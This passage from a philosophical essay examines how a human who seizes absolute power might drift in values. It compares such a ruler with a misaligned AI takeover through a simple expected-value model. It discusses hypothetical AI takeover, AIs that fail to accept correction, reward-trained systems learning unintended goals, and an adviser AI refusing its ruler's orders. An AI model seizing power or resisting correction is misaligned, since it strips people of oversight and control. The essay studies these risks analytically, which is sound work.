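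A ruler who delayed using these methods would preserve, with great accuracy, whatever values he had by then. If change accumulates without limit at the rate assumed earlier, a ruler who waited fifty years would fix values that had a correlation of only 0.33 with those he held when he took power.

An AI adviser would be a milder safeguard. It could warn the ruler about the side effects of an edit meant to help him sleep. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) proposes similar "value-stewardship agents" for ordinary users. Such an agent would keep a record of the user's values, which the user could inspect and dispute, and would make plans that met immediate goals without eroding the user's other values. The proposal leaves open how anyone could reliably tell real moral help from subtle manipulation. A ruler would find this especially hard because he would have few people left to ask.

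The adviser also protects the ruler's values only if he listens to it. If he considers one irreversible edit every ten years and heeds the adviser's warning 99% of the time, he will still probably ignore at least one warning in a thousand years. He might have told the adviser at the start never to let him remove his compassion, but an obedient AI would normally follow his latest order, even if that order was to remove it. An adviser that refused would protect his values better, but the ruler would no longer be fully in charge. The same adviser could tell him how to stay in power for as long as he liked, and he would probably be more willing to take that advice.

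### What the methods would preserve

Finnveden and colleagues warn that their methods would reduce every kind of change in values, including change through reflection that most people would hopefully want. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models how norms might evolve among people who use AI frequently, and highlights a related risk of lock-in across whole societies when the AI's alignment does not adapt as norms change. A ruler's stored copy would be an extreme case, because it would hold one person's values from a single day.

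The institution could instead resist all change except what comes from a few approved sources, such as voting or moral reflection. This is the most attractive version, and Finnveden and colleagues favour it. But a ruler who stays open to good arguments is also open to bad ones that sound good, and checks can't always filter out the bad ones. Stricter checks would protect him better from manipulation, but he would also learn less.

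Finnveden and colleagues accept that their claim would be limited if everyone who reasons about ethics for long enough reaches much the same conclusions. A ruler could then keep distinctive values only by refusing to reason about them, and bad rulers would have the most reason to ban philosophy.

Cruel rulers might also find the rest of the scheme easier to carry out. Waking, testing and discarding thousands of copies of a person could be a terrible thing to do to the copies, so a kind ruler might refuse to do it while a cruel one went ahead. Once running, the scheme would protect either ruler's values equally, so a check that stopped a kind ruler from losing interest in the hungry would also stop a cruel one from starting to care about them.

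## When change is growth and when it is loss

Holding a ruler's values fixed is worth doing only if the values are good, and some rulers start with bad ones. Around 260 BC, the emperor Ashoka conquered Kalinga, on India's east coast. In an inscription some years later, he wrote that 100,000 people had been killed and 150,000 deported, expressed deep remorse, and told his descendants not to seek new conquests. Nearly all the evidence for his remorse comes from his own inscriptions, and he never gave up Kalinga. But if he meant what he wrote, his values had improved, and it would have been a mistake to let a copy of his younger self overrule him.

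Value drift could have made Ashoka's neighbours just as safe as his own change of heart did, for example if somebody had secretly given him a drug that made him gentle. But the case for human rule relies on the ruler's own values guiding the future, so it matters whether the later values grew out of the earlier ones or replaced them. To tell which happened, one could ask whether the earlier self would approve of the change, whether the later self does, whether reasons brought it about, and whether the ruler would have ended up with the same values after learning the same things in a different order.

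### Asking the earlier self and the later self

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined a young nineteenth-century Russian socialist who will inherit vast estates in several years. He means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. If he loses his ideals, he tells her, she should think that he has ceased to exist and that the man asking is only "his corrupted later self". When he does ask, in middle age, she refuses because she thinks that only the young man could release her from the promise and that he no longer exists.

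Parfit thinks she is right. Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, replies that Parfit's account of promises also counts against the young man. If the middle-aged man is a different self who cannot release her, then the young man had no right to give away that other self's inheritance. The husband also hasn't changed completely, since he keeps many of his memories and projects, and his wife made her promise to him, not only to the socialist in him. She has also aged about twenty years, so by Parfit's reasoning her younger self's promise may no longer fully bind her.

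A ruler's subjects don't need to settle who owns the estates, but Beck's objection suggests that an earlier self has no special authority just because it came first. The earlier self may also have worse values. If the young Russian had been willing to let a few villages starve for the sake of the revolution, and lost that willingness as he got to know the villagers, his younger self might have called this corruption too, just as the younger Ashoka might have called the older one weak.

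One way to tell growth from loss is to ask what the earlier self would say if he knew everything the later self knows, but the philosopher L. A. Paul has argued that some of this knowledge can't be passed on. In Paul (2019), *Précis of "Transformative Experience"*, Dracula offers to make you a vampire. All the vampires you meet recommend it, including an old friend, who says you have to become one to understand its value. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches you what something is like in a way that nothing else could, and also changes what you care about. Her real-life examples include having a child, joining the military and emigrating.

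Neither the earlier self nor the later one is a good judge of such a change. A human deciding whether to become a vampire doesn't know what he would be accepting or refusing, and the vampire's later approval may be an effect of the bite. If only the later self had to approve, almost any edit that left a ruler pleased with himself would pass. Some real improvements would fail, because a tyrant who acquired a conscience late in life might find it unbearable and wish he had never had one.

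Paul's critics think people can know more beforehand than she claims. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, Elizabeth Harman argues that someone who has cared for a much younger sibling has some evidence of what parenthood is like, and Amy Kind thinks that someone with a good enough imagination could build on babysitting to imagine it. *Expecting the Unexpected* argues that partial knowledge of a new experience is often enough for people to estimate how desirable they would find it.

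This is probably true of parenthood, which billions of people have tried, but it is less help to the first ruler who becomes an upload or multiplies his intelligence. Sarah Moss, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, points out that statistics about other people's experiences give you knowledge only if you can rule out belonging to an exceptional group. If half of all mothers found childbirth miraculous, but only a tenth of those who declined an epidural did, a woman who had not decided about the epidural could not claim a 50% chance of finding it miraculous. A ruler could send a hundred volunteers through the procedure first, but his absolute power would make him an exception among them, and he would be relying on the word of people the procedure had already changed.

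Bykvist's (2015) review of Paul's book, *Transformative Experience*, describes her own solution as choosing by how much you value discovering what the new life is like, whether or not it turns out to be good. That seems a reasonable way for a private person to decide, but a ruler who became something new out of curiosity would be imposing the risk on everyone he governed.

### Asking how the change happened

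Ashoka's change of heart seems like growth partly because seeing what his war had done gave him a reason for it. Testing whether a ruler had a reason to change works fairly well on easy cases. It rules out changes caused by drugs or brain damage, and it rules out the ruler who came to love her statues after eighty years of praise, since praise is not a reason to stop caring about the hungry.

It works less well on cases of persuasion. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, imagines an altruist who learns that a certain novel regularly turns its readers into egoists and would do the same to him. The novel contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. He now thinks of it as brainwashing, but after reading it he would say that it had shown him a more compelling way to live. If there is no independent truth about what to value, no further fact determines which view is right.

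One possible test is whether the method would have worked with any message. An orator who could have convinced you of anything has not given you a reason, and neither has an AI that praises every decision. But Carlsmith notes that this test would also count against loving your home town, since you would have loved any town you grew up in. And the novel would pass the test, because it persuades people through its content.

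Many welcome changes don't come from an argument. A ruler who had always known that people were starving might begin to care only after he held a starving child. We can't conclude that he has grown just because he says he now appreciates a fact he had merely known. He would say the same if a vivid film of a murder by a member of some minority made him hate the whole minority.

The remaining test, which needs neither self as a judge, would compare copies of an uploaded ruler who read the same books and met the same people in different orders. If they all came to care about animals, that would suggest that something they learned supports doing so. If only those who met a certain vegetarian first came to care, the change would look more like an accident. Ordinary life is full of such accidents, as in Carlsmith's example where you fall for a woman who admires the Stoics, follow her to Delaware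 for her medical training, and end up reading Seneca and spending your time with libertarians.

But accidents of order also determine whom people marry, and nobody thinks a man's love for his wife is a defect because, if he had met another woman first, he would have loved her instead. Agreement among the copies does not prove growth either. Carlsmith considers machines that produce bliss so intense that regular users come to rank it above everything else. If every copy spent time in such a machine, they might all agree, regardless of the order in which they had learned everything else.

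The tests share a further difficulty, which is the main subject of Carlsmith's essay. Many people who doubt that there are objective facts about value think you should value whatever an ideal version of you would value, one that knew everything relevant and had thought it all through. Carlsmith imagines his own ideal version as "Galaxy Joe", who has a brain the size of a galaxy and wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrors. Galaxy Joe can't explain the appeal, except that it is a bit like happiness, and he thinks it would be a terrible mistake to create a field of happy puppies instead. Carlsmith wants to know whether this being has seen something precious or gone mad. But Carlsmith can't check its wishes against his own true values, because on this theory the ideal self's wishes determine what his true values are.

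The theory therefore needs a way to tell which processes produce an ideal self and which produce an impostor. The present self may choose the process badly, and letting the ideal self choose is circular, like a group that can't agree on a voting system and decides to vote on it using the best one. Asking whether the resulting person approves of the process is too easy a test, since a successful brainwasher could make the victim grateful for the brainwashing.

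Carlsmith concludes that at some point you have to decide who to become, because no imagined later self can settle it for you. He still treats such selves as useful advisers. If hardly any plausible improved version of him wants to spend its life eating bricks, then eating bricks is a mistake, even if the versions disagree about much else. The four tests likewise seem most useful as advice. A change is probably a loss if the earlier self would hate it, no reason explains it and it depends on whom the ruler happened to meet, but passing all four tests doesn't guarantee growth.

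These tests of growth don't protect a ruler's subjects if his values were cruel to begin with. Carlsmith accepts that a perfectly consistent being could want others to suffer and make no mistake by its own standards. A sadistic ruler who noticed that his mercy to old friends was inconsistent with his other values, and reasoned his way out of it, might pass every test.

### Living long enough to become someone else

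Even a ruler who could live for centuries might not want to do so without changing. In *The Makropulos Case* (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams discussed Elina Makropulos, a character in a Karel Čapek play who has taken an elixir and been 42 years old for three hundred years. She is cold, indifferent and bored, and she finally stops taking the elixir and dies. Williams thought her boredom was inevitable, because everything that could happen and make sense to a person of her character already had. If her character had changed, she might have stayed interested in life. But people want to go on living because of particular things they want to do or see, and if she had stopped caring about those things, a longer life would not have given her what she had wanted from it.

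John Martin Fischer replied in *Why Immortality Is Not So Bad* (1994) that Williams overlooked pleasures that people can repeat. Someone who climbs a mountain to prove that he can may never want to climb it again, but people go back to music, good food and friends all their lives without tiring of them, provided they leave time in between. This seems right, and it suggests that rulers who live for goals they can achieve only once, such as conquering the world, would get bored much sooner than others.

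The other half of Williams's dilemma is also weaker than it looks. An eight-year-old girl who wants to grow up will lose interest in most of what she now loves, but her wish is not irrational, because she wants a life that develops out of the one she has. Her parents would worry if a pill replaced her interests overnight. The dilemma therefore depends on telling development from replacement. That is harder with a nine-hundred-year-old ruler than with a child, because adults have watched other children grow up and nobody has watched a person live for nine centuries.

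Nick Bostrom uses the same comparison in *Why I Want to Be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (2008). He defines a posthuman as a being with at least one general capacity, such as health, thought or emotion, far beyond what any human could now reach without new technology. He argues that becoming one could be very good by the values people already have. People value being healthy, understanding things, enjoying music and loving one another, and most would welcome a slightly greater capacity for each. It would be a strange coincidence if further increases stopped being improvements exactly at the limits of human biology.

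In his earlier essay *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom drew on David Lewis's theory that something is a value for you if you would want to want it when fully acquainted with it and thinking as clearly as possible. On this theory, some posthuman goods may already be values for people who can't yet see their appeal. The theory is close to the kind Carlsmith questions, and Galaxy Joe could use it to defend his mirrors.

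Bostrom also thinks a person would be more likely to survive such a transformation if the changes were gradual, if the person freely chose each one, if they added capacities without removing old ones, and if the person kept their memories and many of their basic desires and relationships. Small, voluntary steps are not enough by themselves, since Gandhi takes his pills one at a time and by choice. The condition that nothing be lost would have ruled out the first pill. The condition about relationships might be the hardest for a ruler to meet, because he would outlive his old friends unless their lives were extended too.

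Not everyone would accept Bostrom's conclusion about a posthuman ruler. One comment in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* describes a "humanity forever" view, on which a future without recognisably human values might seem empty even if its inhabitants had reflected a great deal and did nothing that people today would find offensive. On this view, a ruler could grow by his own standards and still lead the future away from what made it worth having.

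### Whether an emperor would become good

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who has urged work on human intelligence enhancement, raised the question of a cruel ruler on LessWrong when he asked what would happen if one person became "God-emperor" of the reachable universe. He conjectured that over thousands or millions of years, the better parts of a human mind would prevail because their effects accumulate more than those of the worse parts.

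He sketched two reasons for this. First, nearly everyone deeply wants real company, by which he means things like understanding and being understood, or doing together what neither could do alone. Such company has to come from peers who can surprise you and have some say over their own future, so an emperor who wanted it would have a reason not to subjugate everybody completely. Second, the emperor would pick up habits of thought from his companions, and they from theirs, until in the long run everyone had some influence on everyone else.

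In his other sketch, Benson-Tilsen argued that learning more about people increases your capacity for love and cooperation more than your capacity for hatred, because you can hate a person you know almost nothing about but can't do much to help or understand them. He granted one exception, which is that somebody who knows exactly what you value can also hurt you most. A commenter objected that people know their spouses better than anybody and still divorce bitterly. Benson-Tilsen answered that he meant the capacity for love, which people may not use, and periods much longer than a marriage. Another commenter observed that a psychopath who learns more about people only gets better at exploiting them.

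Thane Ruthenis replied that this assumes the emperor will remain psychologically human for a very long time, with the rest of humanity still around him. He thought something else would probably happen first. The emperor might alter himself into something monstrous, on purpose or by accident. He might freeze his values to prevent the change that Benson-Tilsen hoped for, or surround himself with flatterers so that he never had to change his mind. He might impose some regime on everyone else and forget about them, or kill them. A few rash decisions early on would be enough, and Ruthenis expected an ordinary person with that much power to be impulsive and callous.

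Benson-Tilsen agreed that he was assuming the emperor stayed human, but defended the assumption. He pictured an AI that would not carry out an irreversible change if its user did not understand the consequences and would object if he did. An emperor served by such an AI would lose his humanity only if he really wanted to, and Benson-Tilsen asked why anyone would. Ruthenis answered that a human being has no single settled will for an AI to protect. The AI could follow what the emperor wants now, or what he would want after five days' thought or a course in wisdom, and different courses might lead to different wishes. Ruthenis added that he would freeze one of his own values, by refusing to let an AI look for arguments, even sound ones, against his commitment to human flourishing. Benson-Tilsen suspected that Ruthenis was confused about what he wanted, since human flourishing, properly understood,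 would include staying open to change.

Ruthenis then gave the more ordinary example of a racist who surrounds himself with hand-picked racist friends. They never need anything from outsiders and never have to learn about them, so neither of Benson-Tilsen's mechanisms can start. Ruthenis said such groups don't seem to abandon their views on their own.

Benson-Tilsen expected the rulers to get bored, and asked what they would be doing after a thousand or a million years. Ruthenis thought that they would either keep one another radical forever or gradually change themselves until they were no longer human in the relevant sense. If they got bored, they could erase their own memories and start again, or create new companions, who would share their prejudices.

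Benson-Tilsen accepted the part about created companions and considered what would follow. In a world with no other races, there would be little occasion for racism. The friends might still tell the old jokes, but after enough centuries they would care about other things, probably ones with no natural end, such as mathematics and art, and would come to admire people who were good at them. If their AI had kept the people they despised in an enclosure, they might one day notice that those people had everything they now found interesting, and invite them to join.

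This answer is better than it first appears because it needs no moral awakening: the hatred fades when nothing sustains it. But it does require that the founders left their victims alive, that somebody eventually looks back, and that the friends still take some interest in people. A friend who had come to care only about mathematics would have no particular reason to open the enclosure. The people inside would also have waited a thousand years for the friends to stop hating them.

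Ruthenis's evidence is weak, because groups of bigots who stay bigoted for forty years show little about what they would do after a thousand. His argument about isolation is stronger. A ruler with AI to do the work has no practical need for people who disagree with him, and in the three-week trial of flattering chatbots, users ended up a little less satisfied with the real people in their lives. Benson-Tilsen partly answers this by arguing that most people would not swap their loved ones for improved copies, but that reluctance protects only the people the ruler already loves.

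Much of the argument between Benson-Tilsen and Ruthenis was about different parts of the same calculation. Let h be the chance that an emperor stays human, among real and independent people, for long enough, and k the chance that he becomes good if he does. His chance of becoming good this way is h × k. Benson-Tilsen mostly argued that k is high, and Ruthenis that h is low. If h is 10%, the emperor has at most a 10% chance of becoming good through company and knowledge, even if Benson-Tilsen is completely right about human nature. Neither had a good way to estimate h. The personality studies don't help with estimating k either, since they give no reason to think that cruelty wears off faster than kindness.

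### Whether reflection would bring people to the same values

A ruler might also become good by thinking things through with AI advisers far wiser than any philosopher. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse ask whether most powerful people would, in good conditions, work out what makes the future good and be motivated to pursue it. If so, they write, even a global dictatorship would have a good chance of leading to a "mostly-great" future. A surprising number of people who read their drafts believed this.

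MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, the series that contains the essay, sets the standard high. A mostly-great future has at least half the value of what humanity could achieve if things went exceptionally well. He and Moorhouse think that only a narrow range of futures would qualify, so people who agreed on most moral matters could still miss it. MacAskill writes as though there were a correct moral view, but says that sceptics can read this as the preferences they would have after ideal reflection. (Carlsmith's doubts about ideal reflection then apply.)

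People already agree about a lot, such as the value of health and wealth, but MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that this is because health and wealth are useful for almost any purpose. The agreement may end once people have plenty of both and turn to what they want them for. Somebody who thinks that only pleasure matters might want to turn people into beings that feel something like pure bliss and have hardly any desires. Somebody who thinks that satisfying desires is what matters would regard this as a disaster. Differences in values that have little effect now may lead to very different outcomes as people pursue those values further.

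They also don't think that past moral progress shows where reflection leads. Modern people naturally approve of the history that produced modern values. Much of the progress also happened because mistreated people organised and protested. Chickens can't do that, and digital servants designed to enjoy serving might never do it. Human subjects of an absolute ruler with a loyal AI army would not have much more influence than either group.

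AI advisers could correct a ruler's factual mistakes and bad logic, and could run billions of simulated reflections for him. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this but doubt that people would act on the results. If you were buying your partner a birthday present and suspected that after countless years of ethical thought you would give the money to strangers, you would probably still buy the present. Politicians choose advisers who share their outlook and can help them carry it out, and seldom ask whether the outlook is wrong. Even an adviser who tried to explain the results might fail, just as someone would fail to interest a Sumerian priest in online privacy.

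Wealth might make people more generous, since a second palace is worth less to its owner than the first, but some selfish wishes have no limit. A ruler might always want more shrines to himself, or value two thousand blissful copies of himself twice as much as one thousand. Today's rich also give away little of their income. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the world's billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income.

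The essay's main argument is a dilemma. If there are objective moral truths, reflection might lead everyone to believe them, but the truths would probably seem alien to most people, who could believe them without being motivated by them. If belief automatically motivated people, they might prefer not to find out what the truths are. If there are no such truths, nothing outside people makes their values converge. Even two people who concluded that only pleasure matters would have to agree on which experiences contain the most of it, out of an enormous range that no human has ever had, and shared human preferences are too vague to settle that.

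Even if reflection did lead to agreement, several things could also prevent a good outcome. Humanity could die out, or competition could shape the future without anyone choosing it. False beliefs could spread because they are catchy. The people in charge could also make a choice permanent before they had finished thinking, which is the most relevant danger when one person rules.

MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that widespread convergence is unlikely. They are more hopeful that a minority would reach the right view and bargain with everyone else, though threats could ruin such bargains. MacAskill puts the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at 5% to 10% of what it could be.

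### What convergence would mean for one ruler

If convergence is strong, meaning that reflection would lead nearly anyone to the same good values and move them to act on those values, it hardly matters who takes power. A change that the ruler's earlier self would have hated could then be growth, and the worst thing the ruler could do is stop changing too soon. If his risk of entering a state he would never leave is 1% per century, as assumed earlier, his chance of becoming good would be 90% if it took a thousand years, but only 37% if it took ten thousand.

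Convergence this strong might extend beyond humans. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it less plausible that humans would converge while AIs did not. If the arguments for one moral view were strong enough to persuade a cruel human, they might well persuade many other kinds of mind.

If convergence is weak, and only one person in a thousand would reach the right values and act on them, then a ruler picked at random has a 0.1% chance of being one of them, and someone who seizes power may well have a lower chance. If a million people shared power instead, about a thousand of them would hold the right values. They could bargain for what they cared about most, perhaps by taking some distant galaxies and leaving ours to people with more ordinary tastes. A sole ruler who owns everything has no need to trade with them. Nobody could make him give them anything, though he might do so out of kindness or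 doubt about his own views.

If reflection leads each ruler to different values, with no convergence at all, a ruler who reflects may still count as having grown, but his subjects might find the result no better than drift. People who lived under a kind ruler would then have reason to hope that she never examined her values too closely and simply went on wanting no one to be hungry. Those under a cruel ruler would have to hope for drift. If new influences gradually replaced whatever had set his values apart from other people's, then after three centuries he would have a nearly even chance of being kinder than the average person, even though no one, including himself, had reasoned him into it.

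## How drift changes the comparison with a misaligned AI

The commenter who imagined Elon Musk as emperor of known space wondered whether Musk would end up alien. That could mean that he would want things no human now wants, think in ways no human can now follow, or make a world worth little by our standards. A misaligned AI might be alien in all three ways, but they don't have to occur together.

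An enhanced ruler might reason with concepts nobody else could grasp and still want, as she always had, for nobody to go hungry. Another ruler might come to care only about sorting pebbles by colour, but his subjects could live very well if he left the government to AI systems that kept everyone fed and free. A sadistic ruler could think and want as humans ordinarily do, since cruelty is as human as kindness, and his subjects might still wish they had never been born.

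Yudkowsky also thinks a strange future can be valuable, although people often take him to be defending the familiar. In *Value is Fragile* he says he would welcome a galaxy of beings whose pleasures he couldn't understand. He fears a dull future, such as one run by a mind that always feels it has just made a discovery but never makes any, or by a machine that makes discoveries while nobody is conscious to enjoy them.

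The choice between a ruler and an AI should depend on how valuable the resulting world would be, and strange desires or thinking are only evidence about that.

### A simple model

Let H be the value of the future under a ruler who stays human, meaning that his values remain within the range of people alive today. Let U be its value under a ruler who has drifted out of that range, and A its value under a misaligned AI. An empty universe scores 0 and the best future humanity could achieve scores 1. Finally, let s be the chance that the ruler stays human until he has committed most of the world's resources to some use. On average, human rule is then worth

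sH + (1 − s)U

Nobody knows any of these values, so the numbers are only an illustration. Suppose H is 0.4, and U and A are both 0.1. Human rule leads by 0.3 if the ruler is certain to stay human, and by 0.03 if he has a one-in-ten chance of staying human. The lead never reverses, because drift can at worst make this ruler as bad as the AI.

Now suppose A is 0.2, so that the AI is better than a drifted ruler. The AI then comes out ahead if s is below

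(A − U)/(H − U) = 0.1/0.3

or one third.

| Chance of staying human (s) | Value of human rule | Lead if A = 0.1 | Lead if A = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 1/3 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 1/10 | 0.13 | 0.03 | −0.07 |

If a ruler would probably become as bad as a misaligned AI, there is less reason to care which of them wins, but no reason to prefer the AI. Anyone arguing for preferring the AI would also have to show that a drifted ruler would be worse.

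A smaller lead still matters, because work that prevents AI takeover can make human takeover easier. A method for making AI obedient might turn some AI takeovers into human ones, but also turn some futures in which many people share power into human takeovers. Suppose a shared future is worth 0.6 and A is 0.1. If the ruler is certain to stay human, replacing an AI takeover with a human one gains 0.3, and replacing a shared future with a human takeover loses 0.2. The method then does good overall if it replaces more than two AI takeovers for every three shared futures. If s is 0.1, the gain is 0.03 and the loss is 0.47, so the method would have to replace about sixteen AI takeovers for every shared future.

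These examples assume that the ruler starts out better than the AI, which may be wrong. If H is only 0.05, an AI worth 0.1 is better from the start, and a ruler who drifted to a U of 0.1 would have improved.

### If value is fragile

On the strictest view of fragility, U and A are both close to zero. Human rule is then worth about sH and the AI almost nothing, so human rule is worth more however likely the ruler is to drift.

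This is less reassuring if fragility lowers H too, as it may. Yudkowsky thinks a future of people in experience machines, living perfect but illusory lives, would be almost worthless. Carlsmith has friends who would be happy with such a future. If they still felt that way after reflection, a world run by one of them would score near zero by Yudkowsky's standards, even if the ruler's values never drifted. Carlsmith also compares two kinds of utilitarian who may agree about nearly everything today. With unlimited power, the one who wants as much happiness as possible would fill the universe with bliss, while the one who wants only to prevent suffering would leave it empty.

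If H, U and A are all near zero, it hardly matters who rules, and drift can't make the outcome much worse. Carlsmith suggests that the alignment problem then looks less about values and more about the balance of power. People have never had identical values, and they manage to live together partly because nobody can impose theirs on everyone else. He adds that a balance of power isn't enough either, because a world of rival AIs that wanted staples and thumbtacks could be perfectly balanced and still contain nothing good.

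A commenter on his essay objected that if people with different values were such a threat, ordinary population growth would be bad for us, since every new person reduces our share of power. Yet a world of eight billion people is probably better for each of us than a world of 800 million. This is a good reply to anyone who fears all differences in values. But new people are harmless largely because they have to trade with everyone else and obey the same laws, and an absolute ruler doesn't have to do either.

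### Whether a drifted ruler would be worse than the AI

In an essay for Forethought, Davidson gives several reasons to rank the AI above a human ruler. He argues that evolution rewarded our ancestors for being selfish whenever they could get away with it, and that ordinary life still does. Developers can choose what to reward in an AI and can watch it far more closely than anyone watches a child. He therefore expects the average AI to live up to human moral standards better than the average person does.

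However, an AI that seizes power differs from the average AI. Davidson first pictures the possible values of humans and AIs as two bell curves, with the AI curve centred on better values but much wider. If only agents whose values fall below some threshold seize power, the AIs that do so could have worse values than the humans that do, because the AI curve extends further towards bad values.

He then rejects this picture, because he thinks whether an agent seizes power depends more on its respect for rules and other people's control than on how good its goals are. An AI takeover would show that training had failed to make the AI accept correction, but it would be weaker evidence that training had failed to give it decent goals. If he is right, A could be well above zero.

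Davidson also expects humans who seize power to be more vengeful and sadistic than AIs, and drift would not necessarily remove these traits. A ruler who edits away his guilt so that he can sleep may keep his grudges, because they don't keep him awake in the same way. Many of the feelings a ruler would most like to lose protect other people, so he could keep his human vanity and appetites but have very little sympathy left.

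Such a ruler might be worse than having no people at all. If U is −0.2 because he keeps people alive to torment them, H is 0.4 and A is 0.1, the break-even chance rises to 0.3/0.6, or one half. An indifferent AI might kill everyone, but it would have no reason to torture them for pleasure.

AIs may also make fewer disastrous mistakes than human rulers. Davidson thinks competence matters a great deal, because a foolish ruler could mishandle threats from other powers or make commitments that backfire. But a ruler could get competent advice from AI, so the risk of such mistakes counts only against rulers who ignore that advice.

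Whether a misaligned AI's future would have any value depends partly on what the AI is like. *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* (2018), by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, separates two questions that people often confuse: whether an AI is trying to do what its makers want, and whether we should be glad if it achieved its goals. Christiano argues that AIs may resemble corporations as much as children, in response to people who think of AIs as our children and would be happy to let them inherit the future. An automated PepsiCo that spread through the galaxy maximising profit, for example, might or might not be worth anything.

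His most hopeful case is a civilisation that evolves inside a computer simulation of the Earth. Its members would be social creatures who had evolved as we did, and nobody would have trained them to obey humans. He suggests watching how they behave, and handing over our world only if they would do the same for another civilisation in our position. According to *Thinking About Morally Valuable Unaligned AI*, he still concludes that an aligned AI would be preferable.

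A ruler or an AI that seized the world would do badly on Christiano's test, since either would have shown that it would rather take control than share it. The test gives no reason to prefer one to the other, and it suggests that the AIs most likely to make good successors would not take over.

*Analyzing the Moral Value of Unaligned AIs* is more optimistic, and argues that people rate AI futures low largely because they picture a paperclip maximiser. One critic in the comments gave several reasons to expect less value from unaligned AIs, but granted that none of them made a clear and strong case. A Forethought essay on handing control to AI argues that if there are no objective values, philosophically reflective AIs would produce an upgraded version of human values instead of discovering alien truths. That may be true of AIs that start from human values and care about getting ethics right,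 but a misaligned AI might do neither.

There are also good reasons to rank the drifted ruler above a misaligned AI. Drift starts from human values, and in the personality studies something seems to pull people back toward the average. A ruler who changed in that way would stay within the human range. He would probably need enhancement, a faulty upload or repeated editing to move outside it, and even then he might keep many of his original values.

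Davidson himself worries that developers may train future AIs largely on tasks in automated environments, which reward an AI for finishing work and never for being kind. The AI might then come to want things like steady progress and well-organised code, or to dislike running out of time. If it took over, it might use the future for something with almost no value to humans. A commenter on his essay added that networks trained by reward often learn goals quite different from the intended ones, and doubted that people would recognise the goals of a more complex system.

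The same commenter thought an AI takeover much more likely to cause human extinction. Even a bad ruler would want people around, the commenter reasoned, because most human desires beyond physical needs involve other people, whether the ruler wants to be loved or feared. Someone replied that a dictator could replace people with AI companions who were funnier, braver and better company. Drift strengthens this reply, because a ruler who had spent two centuries with such companions might no longer miss humans.

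The best argument for U is that the future can still improve if people survive. Suppose a drifted ruler's world is worth 0.1 if nothing changes, but has a chance r of recovering to 0.5 after he dies, loses power or has a change of heart. Its average value is then 0.1 + 0.4r. A one-in-four chance of recovery would raise this to 0.2, and an AI worth 0.2 would then no longer be better at any value of s.

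Rulers could make recovery much less likely than that. MacAskill points out in his Forethought essay on path-dependence that a dictator with advanced technology could design his future subjects to approve of him. He would then have little need for secret police, because the people living under him would not be trying to bring about a recovery.

A ruler whose values drift but who hasn't altered his mind is probably better than a misaligned AI, unless he was cruel to begin with. If he has heavily edited or enhanced himself, it is unclear which is better, and the answer depends mostly on whether he lost his sympathy before his taste for domination.

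### When the important decisions are made

Drift matters only if it happens before the ruler makes the decisions that lock in the future. MacAskill expects AGI to speed up technology so much that humanity makes many of these decisions within years or decades. How to settle space may be one of them. He estimates that sending small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way, and to other galaxies, might take only minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever claims them first could hold them indefinitely.

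Suppose a ruler has a 1% chance each year of drifting out of the human range. His chance of still being within it is 82% after 20 years, 37% after a century and 5% after three centuries. With H at 0.4, U at 0.1 and A at 0.2, human rule stays ahead of a misaligned AI for about 109 years. If he commits everything within 20 years, its lead is about 0.15, not much less than the 0.2 it would have without drift.

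This favours human rule, but a ruler can claim resources before deciding what to do with them. The spacecraft MacAskill describes would build radio telescopes on arrival to receive further instructions. A ruler could therefore claim a thousand galaxies in the twentieth year of his reign and still be choosing what to build there in the five-hundredth. In the model, he has committed those galaxies only once he can no longer change the instructions, or never will.

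Drift could also be fast. If the 1% applies to each year of experience, an upload running at 1,000 times normal speed would reach the break-even point in about 40 days. A biological ruler could get a brain implant in his first decade, or accept the edits that help him sleep after the violence of the takeover.

A ruler who feared that his values would drift could make all his decisions about the future binding early, while he still held the values he took power with. That would protect the future from drift, but it would also lock in the choices of someone who had just won a struggle for the world and had hardly begun to think about what to do with it. If reflection would have improved his values, the future would lose that improvement too.

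### If our descendants would drift anyway

In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* (2023), Hanson argues that much of the fear of AI is fear of any very different future. He assumes that human cultures can vary enormously, that over the last 100,000 years they have changed at rates that roughly follow technological and economic change, and that this change is likely to become more than 50 times faster in the next century or so. If so, our descendants will soon have values very different from ours, and we may live to meet them, so we could come into conflict with stronger humans.

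Hanson then asks how this differs from one AI suddenly improving itself and taking over. One difference is that the AI is made of metal and mathematics, which he doubts can matter so much. Another is that it supposedly changes faster, which he finds implausible. A third is that a single AI is less likely than a whole world changing together to respect the property of the people left behind. Most people who responded said that future humans would surely share more of our values, but Hanson says they couldn't explain much about why.

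Hanson's argument applies only partly to a human ruler. The cultural change he describes comes from many people and firms competing, and from each generation replacing the last, whereas an absolute ruler could stop most competition and might never be replaced. The difference Hanson takes most seriously also counts against the ruler, because someone who controls the world alone has as little need to respect other people's property as a single AI does.

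Carlsmith replied to Hanson in the essay before *An even deeper atheism*. He argued that if Hanson is right, and our descendants' values would drift even without AI until their world was worthless to us on reflection, then anyone who cares about the future has a reason to influence descendants' values more, and no new reason to be relaxed about AI's values. *Robin Hanson and I Talk About AI Risk* similarly argues that earlier humans don't endorse such drift, so it can't excuse an AI takeover.

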